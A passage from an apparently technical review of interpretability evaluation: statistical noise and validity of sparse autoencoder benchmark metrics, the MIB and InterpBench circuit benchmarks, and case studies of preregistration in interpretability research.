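| TPP, 500 latents off | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

TPP with ten latents turned off is nearly useless for a single comparison, because two autoencoders would have to differ by more than the average score to be told apart. Autointerpretability looks stable here because each score is an average over 1,000 latents.

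RAVEL's overall score is the average of two scores, one for changing the chosen fact and one for preserving the others. Each of the two has a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but the overall score has a standard deviation of 0.001. The two must therefore move in opposite directions from run to run, so reporting only one gives a much noisier result.

Chanin gives multipliers of about 1.6 and 1.0, instead of 3.93, for averages over three and five runs. The formula printed beside them gives about 2.3 and 1.5, so the published values are too small.

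None of these thresholds account for variation between training seeds. A difference of 0.005 on sae-probes with one latent may be reliable for two particular autoencoders, but it does not establish that one training method is better than another.

### Do the scores improve with training?

Chanin then trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders for 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 points during training, assuming that a good metric should rise. With 50 or more latents switched off, both SCR and TPP fell over training for all four autoencoders. With ten switched off, TPP rose for all four, while SCR fell for the two BatchTopK autoencoders. Chanin's summary that TPP gets worse with training therefore applies only to the larger settings. Chanin treats ten latents as the standard setting, whereas Karvonen and colleagues based their main results on 20.

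The assumption may be wrong, because longer training could spread a concept over more latents. Switching off ten of them would then remove less of the concept even though the reconstruction has improved, and a falling score would be correct. This explanation is less convincing when the test switches off 500 latents.

The same four autoencoders show how well each metric distinguishes designs. For sae-probes, the spread between autoencoders was 5.4 to 6.6 times as large as the jitter between checkpoints. The ratio was 1.8 for autointerpretability and about 14 for reconstruction error. But Chanin trained each design only once, so part of the spread may come from the random seed.

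In a harder test, Chanin used four versions of the Matryoshka autoencoder that differed in one hyperparameter, with three training seeds each, and split the variance of each metric into three parts.

| Metric | Between versions | Between training seeds | Between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, overall score | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Autointerpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
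| TPP, 10 latents off | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, 10 latents off | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

On the original sparse probing test, the training seed affected results far more than the version did, so a comparison using one training run per version would mostly have reflected differences between seeds.

Chanin counts a share above 20% as reliable evidence of a difference between versions, because simulated noise exceeded that level less than once in 1,000 trials. Seven of the 34 metrics passed this threshold: four reconstruction measures, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL's overall score. But the simulation treats the nine checkpoints from one training run as independent, although they share a seed.

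It is safer to treat the 12 training runs as the independent units and compare the variation between versions with the variation between seeds. A rough calculation from the published shares gives F ratios of about 10 for sae-probes with one latent, 8 with five latents, and 2.9 for RAVEL. The threshold for significance at the 5% level is 4.1, so the differences between versions remain significant on sae-probes but not on RAVEL.

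On nine of the 34 metrics, including SCR and TPP with ten latents turned off, a different version scored best with each of the three seeds. If the winner were chosen at random from the four versions each time, all three winners would differ 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 of the 34 metrics. Chanin acknowledges that the count is not evidence by itself. The four versions may also be almost equally good, in which case a valid metric should not separate them.

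Each of these training runs took about three hours on one H100 graphics processor. At that rate, 17 runs for each of two methods would take about 100 hours, which many research groups could manage for their main comparison.

### Do the scores track known features?

To check whether the scores measure the right thing, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five types on them, each large enough to represent only about the 4,096 most common features. Chanin measured each autoencoder's true quality as the average cosine similarity between each latent's decoder vector and the feature matched to it. The table shows the rank correlation between that quality and the SCR and TPP scores.

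| Metric | 10 latents off | 100 latents off | 500 latents off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare for the autoencoders to learn | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

With 500 latents turned off, better autoencoders tended to get worse SCR scores. With ten turned off, SCR correlated well with quality, but it ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP with ten latents turned off had no clear relation to quality. It also correlated more strongly for features that the autoencoders should not have learned, so it seems to measure something else.

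Chanin also reports that when ten latents were turned off, SCR's correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across three variants of the artificial data. Each correlation comes from only five trained autoencoders, so chance could explain much of the range.

Sparse probing did better. For single common features, its correlation with quality was +0.49 to +0.76, depending on the number of latents in the probe. But with 16 latents, accuracy was close to its ceiling, with nearly every autoencoder above 0.99 even though their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Autointerpretability and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin could not test them this way.

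### Which scores are still worth using?

Noël cites Chanin's audit as finding that SCR and TPP fail three independent checks, but Chanin claims only that they fail more than one. With ten latents turned off, the results are mixed. TPP rises with training, but it is very noisy and unrelated to true quality. SCR is only moderately noisy and is related to true quality, although it falls with training for two of the four autoencoders. Chanin's advice to avoid both metrics is well supported for TPP with ten latents turned off and for SCR with 50 or more, but less so for SCR with ten.

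Chanin recommends sae-probes as the most reliable metric, but it can't replace the others because it doesn't detect a broken decoder. In one control, Chanin shuffled an autoencoder's decoder vectors so that each latent added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and the autointerpretability score at 0.790, because neither test uses the decoder. SCR fell from 0.21 to about zero, and RAVEL from 0.70 to 0.29.

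Without SCR and TPP, Matryoshka keeps three of its five first places, on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that a short extra round of training slightly lowered SCR and TPP scores. Ordinary training can lower both scores too, so this is weak evidence that the extra round did any harm.

### A benchmark for circuits and causal variables

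*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding circuits and methods for finding causal variables. A causal variable is a quantity in a proposed algorithm, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The benchmark has four tasks, including IOI, and four language models, plus a small network whose circuit is known. It fixes the counterfactual for every prompt, which removes one of the choices that make circuits hard to compare.

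Researchers often disagree about how large a circuit should be, so the benchmark scores a method over many sizes. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the model's connections, one of its two circuit scores is

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk,$$

where 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues approximate it from ten sizes between 0.1% and 100%. By this formula, 80% of the score depends on circuits with more than a fifth of the model's connections, and only about 2% depends on circuits with up to 2% of them. Researchers who want a small circuit may therefore need a different ranking.

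Lower scores are better. A method that recovers nothing until it includes the whole model would score 0.75, and random circuits scored 0.68 to 0.75. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average, often scoring below 0.10. Its advantage over random circuits is clear without error bars, but smaller differences between methods need them. On IOI in Gemma-2-2B, two versions of the method scored 0.03 and 0.04, and the results table marks 0.03 as best. Mueller and colleagues averaged the random circuits' scores over three seeds but give no intervals for the methods in their main results.

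In the causal variable results, the ranking of methods can depend on how the researchers summarise the layers. On one science question task in Gemma-2-2B, they looked for the variable that holds the answer. Distributed alignment search, which uses the proposed algorithm to learn directions, averaged 88% across layers, and a method that selects ordinary neurons averaged 82%. In each method's best layer, the neuron method scored higher, with 99% against 94%. Autoencoder latents did worse than neurons on both summaries (70% on average and 89% in the best layer), so that finding is more secure.

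The benchmark is stricter than SAEBench about keeping test data hidden. Users upload their circuits, and a server scores them on prompts the users can't see. For IOI, these prompts contain new names and objects, which prevents a method from succeeding by fitting particular names. The paper does not mention new sentence templates, although circuits can depend heavily on the template.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition using this benchmark, two approaches worked particularly well for circuits: combining several search methods and filtering out components whose effects were unstable. Stability checks can thus improve a circuit as well as describe its uncertainty.

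### Networks with known circuits

For ordinary language models, nobody knows the correct circuit, so a benchmark can only measure faithfulness. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead built 86 small transformers with known circuits, 85 of them from simple programs and one from a simplified version of the IOI circuit. For each transformer, they proceeded as follows:

1. Assign each step of the known algorithm to particular components of a new transformer.
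2. Swap activations between inputs in both the algorithm and the transformer, and train the transformer to give the same output as the algorithm.
3. Swap activations in the remaining components too, and penalise any change in the output.

The third step stops the network from doing part of the task outside the intended circuit. It also makes the networks easier to analyse than natural ones, because it rules out backup heads like those in GPT-2 small.

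Gupta and colleagues tested five search methods on 16 of the networks and found that ACDC performed better than one version of a rival method (p ≈ 0.0004). Using many networks helps with this kind of comparison because each can count as an independent unit.

| Suite | Correct answer known | Hidden test data | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench | No | None described | No repeated training runs or intervals in the text |
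| MIB | For one small network | Yes | Random control averaged over three seeds, no intervals in the main results |
| InterpBench | Yes | No, networks and circuits are public | Significance test between search methods |

The method with the best faithfulness may not be the one that best recovers a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues also ran their search methods on a network with a known IOI circuit, built in the InterpBench style. They measured how often each method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. The version of integrated gradients with the best average faithfulness scored 0.71, while the cruder method without integrated gradients scored 0.73 to 0.78.

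Exact activation patching scored 0.28. The paper suggests that the method had too few examples, and that the effects of single connections may not predict their joint effect, but neither reason obviously explains a score so far below chance. Random scores averaged 0.44 over three seeds when they should average 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths on this one network may mean little. Repeating the comparison on InterpBench's other 85 networks would show much more reliably which methods find the correct circuit.

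## Does preregistration suit interpretability research?

Researchers who design their own experiments instead of using a shared test suite can still commit to a metric and a dataset through preregistration, which means recording their choices before they see the results. Preregistration suits interpretability research that tests a definite claim on new prompts or models. It is much less useful while researchers are still looking for a claim to test.

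Preregistration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing its result. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* with predictions of how widely social media posts spread. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least 10 re-posts can be close to 100% accurate, because few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of re-posts from the same data explains only about 35% of the variance. A researcher who tried both could publish only the more impressive result. A plan written in advance would let readers see the switch, though it wouldn't prevent it.

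The plan wouldn't help the researcher choose a version, though. Someone could preregister the easy version and honestly report near-perfect accuracy. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that preregistration doesn't fix a poor metric or unrepresentative data. A researcher could, for example, preregister the SCR score with 500 latents switched off, although better autoencoders tended to score worse on it in Chanin's simulations. Preregistering a patching test wouldn't help either if all the prompts came from similar templates.

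### Predictions, plans and registered reports

| Form | What researchers commit to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Public predictions | The results they expect, often with probabilities | How they run and analyse the experiments |
| Frozen analysis plan | Hypotheses, data, metric and decision rules | Whether they publish a disappointing result |
| Registered report | A plan that reviewers accept before the experiments | Problems that the reviewers also missed |

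Registered reports address publication bias because acceptance doesn't depend on the results. Two NeurIPS workshops, in 2020 and 2021, reviewed papers this way. Registered reports are harder to organise than frozen plans because they need qualified reviewers, whereas a frozen plan needs only a third party to record the date. The interpretability studies below used predictions or frozen plans.

### A template and six interviews

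Machine learning researchers usually have to tune a model before they can specify it fully, so Hofman and colleagues split their template into two phases. Researchers complete phase A before any training and phase B after tuning but before using the test data. The last column of the table applies the template to an invented probing study.

| Phase | What the researcher records | Invented example |
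|---|---|---|
| A | Question and outcome | Can a probe tell from activations whether an answer is correct? |
| A | Features, training data and test data | Layer 12 activations, 500 questions for training and 200 others for testing |
| A | Data transformations, metric and baselines | No filtering, area under the curve, the same probe on an untrained network |
| B | Final method, seeds and hyperparameters | Logistic regression, seed 42, penalty chosen by cross-validation |
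| B | Any earlier access to the test data | None |
| B | Secondary analyses and changes to phase A | Layer 14 instead of 12, because it did better in validation |

Researchers may explore the data before phase A, for example to find missing values, but they may not examine how the features relate to the outcome. They may change the plan later if they declare the change.

Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the template in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome variables. Several needed reminders to commit to their choices. The researchers think that, without the template, several would have tried both classification and regression and chosen between them by training performance. One student planned to replace missing values with the mean, later decided that the most common value would be better, but used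 the mean because it was in the plan.

The researchers then asked what the students would do if accuracy on the test data was disappointing. Three would have followed the plan. The other three described changing the model or its settings and reusing the test data, which would bias the reported accuracy unless they disclosed doing so.

This is good evidence that researchers can easily bias their results by accident, but weaker evidence that the template prevents it. The three students gave these answers after using the template, and two of them thought they could keep updating their preregistration. The study also had no comparison group, and the researchers were there to remind people of the rules. With only six students, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would reuse the test data is 12% to 88%.

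### Forecasts about a maze-solving network

In 2023, a team led by Alex Turner (TurnTrout) studied a network trained to move a mouse through mazes to cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and the team wanted to know what the network would do when the cheese was elsewhere. After the team finished its first phase of experiments but before it published the results, Turner asked readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to post their forecasts as public comments. The team members had recorded their own predictions during the project and promised to publish them later. Turner also committed to sharing the results whether or not they were impressive.

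Some questions had answers that anyone could check, such as whether linear probes halfway through the network would recover the cheese's position with over 70% accuracy. Others depended on the team's own judgement. One was the probability that the team would conclude that the network had separate parts for seeking the cheese and the corner, to which a reader answered "conclude what you want%". Another reader warned that people can easily explain away a failed prediction while keeping their favourite assumptions, and suggested also recording what to expect if a particular assumption was true and if it was false.

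In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) used 8,000 mazes to model when the mouse went to the cheese. As they had predicted, the straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the length of the path. However, the distance from the fork in the path to the top-right corner had the opposite effect to the one they expected, and they say they don't fully understand why. Turner's hunch that changing one activation would redirect the mouse was also correct, but he hadn't recorded it as a prediction.

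These forecasts did not fix the analysis in advance. The team noticed the relevant factors by watching the mouse, tried 11 measures of distance and position, and kept the four that improved accuracy on mazes outside the training set. The reported accuracy of 83.3% on 2,000 held-out mazes is therefore probably slightly too high, but the bias should be small compared with the 14-point gain over always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese.

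### A blind test on 300 new networks

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, a proposal listed at the ICML conference in 2026, makes preregistration part of a procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate:

1. **Predict.** Derive a testable prediction from the proposed mechanism, preregister it, and only then generate the test data from new networks.
2. **Intervene.** Alter the mechanism at different strengths, with suitable controls.
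3. **Validate.** Test whether the claim still holds under different conditions, without changing any hyperparameters.

Bugaud used preregistration in a study of Elman networks, simple recurrent networks that process a sequence one step at a time. The proposed mechanism involved dimensions of the network's internal state that stay the same whatever the input. On 300 new networks, the predictions had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.97. At the preregistered cut-off, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they included 92.0% of the actual positives.

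Bugaud also tested 15 candidate hypotheses against preregistered thresholds and rejected 13. Reporting the rejections helps readers judge how much selection took place. If all 15 hypotheses were false and each had a 5% chance of passing, at least two would pass in 17% of such studies. But luck is unlikely to explain this mechanism's AUROC of 0.97 on 300 new networks.

The procedure works best when researchers can train many networks, which is easy with small recurrent networks but rarely possible with large language models. For a large model, researchers could test their predictions on new prompts instead.

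### A frozen plan and a reversed result

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, froze a full analysis plan for a study of Gemma-2-2B. Holonomy is the rotation of a set of directions after it is carried around a closed loop. For example, an arrow carried around a large triangle on a globe without being turned comes back pointing in a different direction because the surface is curved. Richards measured the rotation around small loops in the model's activation space and divided it by the loop's area. Richards predicted that planes defined by two active latents would have more holonomy than planes defined by one active and one inactive latent.

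Richards fixed the hypotheses, design and analysis in advance, and set 25% as the smallest difference that would matter. The planes with two active latents had about 26% less holonomy (95% confidence interval 14% to 36%).

The prediction clearly failed, and the interval excludes zero, which supports a reversal. Richards also describes the reversal as large enough to matter, but this is less certain. The threshold corresponds to a 20% reduction on the study's logarithmic scale, and the interval includes smaller reductions. The preregistered rule would also have counted a precise result of no difference as "falsified", so that verdict alone doesn't establish a reversal.

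Some of the plan changed or proved impossible:

- Before collecting the experimental data, Richards discovered that the planning measurements came from the wrong place in the network. Richards corrected this using reserved pilot data and froze the plan again.
- A planned check on whether the measured points resembled natural activations could not work with 390 activations in a 2,304-dimensional space. Richards used the substitute named in the plan.
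- Random planes overlapped too little in magnitude with the other types for a fair three-way comparison, so Richards gave no verdict on it.

The plan also specified a comparison that is hard to interpret. Richards chose the strongest suitable pair of active latents for one type of plane and a random inactive latent for the other. The difference between the planes could therefore reflect the strength of the activations instead of their meaning. In a later check, a measure of overall distortion around the loop explained about 40% of the variation in that difference. Preregistration makes it less likely that Richards searched for a surprising result, but it doesn't establish what caused the difference.

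### Failed predictions and changed thresholds

Another researcher committed predictions to a public repository before training small transformers on maze paths and web-server logs. The hypothesis was that a network's activations contain a feature only if the network needs it to predict the next token. For features the network didn't need, a probe's accuracy should therefore have been at most 0.10 higher than on an untrained network. It was 0.15 higher for the starting position in a maze and 0.22 higher for a running count in the logs. (The second figure includes a correction that the researcher added after seeing the result.)

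The researcher had weakened the hypothesis after the maze result to allow for features copied from the input. The revised hypothesis correctly predicted another property of the logs. Because the predictions were public, readers can tell that the researcher used the maze result to revise the hypothesis and that only the logs were a test of the revised version.

Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, gives the status of each analysis in an appendix. The paper examines whether models compute values that they never write down, such as $a + b$ in a problem whose answer is $a + b - c$. A probe might appear to find $a + b$ when the activations contain only copies of $a$ and $b$. The main labels are:

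- **Preregistered:** Shalev Merin froze the thresholds and possible verdicts before the run.
- **Exploratory:** the code contained a decision rule before the data existed, but there was no frozen plan.
- **Pilot:** the run helped to design a later study and had no decision rule.
- **Post hoc:** Shalev Merin added the analysis later, sometimes after writing down how to interpret the result.

The label "preregistered" can be misleading on its own. In the first study of $a + b$, the key score was 0.118, below the preregistered threshold of 0.15. Shalev Merin then set a threshold of 0.025 for the second study, which scored 0.052. Both studies were preregistered, but the second passed only because its threshold was lower. Readers can see this because the appendix states when the threshold changed.

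Shalev Merin also replaced a test that didn't work. The test compared addition and subtraction problems to check whether the value in the activations followed the operation. It failed on a case where it should have succeeded, because the model was about to write the value. After an exploratory analysis of the failure, Shalev Merin froze a new version and tried it on new controls. One control model solved only 78% of the problems, below the required 80%, and Shalev Merin replaced it with another. The new test passed, but a later preregistered study found that it also gave positive results where the value was present but unused.

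### Who held the timestamps?

| Study | Where the record was | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| TurnTrout's questionnaire | Readers' forecasts in public forum comments, the team's own forecasts with the team | When readers made their forecasts, but not when the team did |
| Bugaud's test | The abstract names no registry or repository | That Bugaud claims to have preregistered the test |
| Richards's holonomy study | The author's public repository, with an archived copy on Zenodo | What the plan contained and how it changed, but not whether Richards had already seen the measurements |
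| Mazes and web-server logs | The author's public repository | What the author predicted, and the recorded date |
| Shalev Merin's arithmetic studies | The author's private repository, with a list of dates published later | When GitHub received the plans, according to the author's list |

These records differ in how much readers must trust the author. Git, the software that manages such repositories, lets users set the date of a saved change. The time GitHub received the change is better evidence, if outsiders can check it. Shalev Merin published these times, but could not retrieve the time of the first run for five studies. Zenodo keeps its own date for Richards's archive, but the archive includes the results, so that date can't prove that the plan came first.

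Registries such as OSF and AsPredicted timestamp a plan and let researchers keep it private until publication, which protects them if they worry that others might copy their ideas.

### Can researchers just run the experiment first?

The ease of running experiments is a bigger problem for preregistration than private repositories. An interpretability researcher can often patch a model in minutes, look at the result and then preregister the experiment, which would be harder to do with a medical trial. If there is no real effect, testing ten independent samples of prompts gives at least one p-value below 0.05 about 40% of the time. The researcher could then preregister the random seed that produced it, and even a perfect timestamp would not reveal this.

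The best protection is test data that the researcher could not have used earlier. Another person could write the prompts after the researcher submits the plan, or a benchmark could keep them hidden on a server, as MIB does. Researchers could also agree to take the random seed from a public lottery draw held after registration. Bugaud's rule that preregistration must come before the test data is useful, but an author who can generate new networks privately could still test the prediction before registering it.

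Another objection is that most interpretability research is exploratory. Wang and colleagues could not have listed the 26 heads of the IOI circuit before looking for them, but once they had found the circuit, they could have frozen it, along with a faithfulness metric and a threshold, and tested it on sentence templates not used in the search. The plan would cover only this final test and would not restrict exploration. One student in Hofman and colleagues' study first worried that preregistration would have prevented useful earlier work on transformers, then realised that the work was exploratory and didn't need it.

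Splitting the data does leave fewer prompts for each stage, but new prompts are often cheap to write. New models are much more expensive.

Rigid plans can also commit researchers to a bad measure. Shalev Merin preregistered a rule for deciding whether a model used $a + b$, which compared the effect of changing that value with the effect of changing $a - b$. The rule gave the verdict "not used", but later tests showed that the comparison was weak. A comparison with random changes, added afterwards, gave "unclear". Publishing both verdicts, with the reason for the change, is better than hiding the original or treating it as final. Researchers can catch some of these problems by trying the measure on a case with a known answer before freezing the plan.

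None of this shows that preregistration makes interpretability findings replicate more often. In all five cases the researchers chose to record predictions, and there is no comparison group. Even if preregistered studies did replicate more often, the reason could be that careful researchers are more likely to preregister, as Hofman and colleagues point out. A fair test would randomly assign some projects to be preregistered and others not, then have other teams repeat them all. Detecting an increase in the replication rate from 50% to 70% with 80% probability would take about 93 projects in each group.
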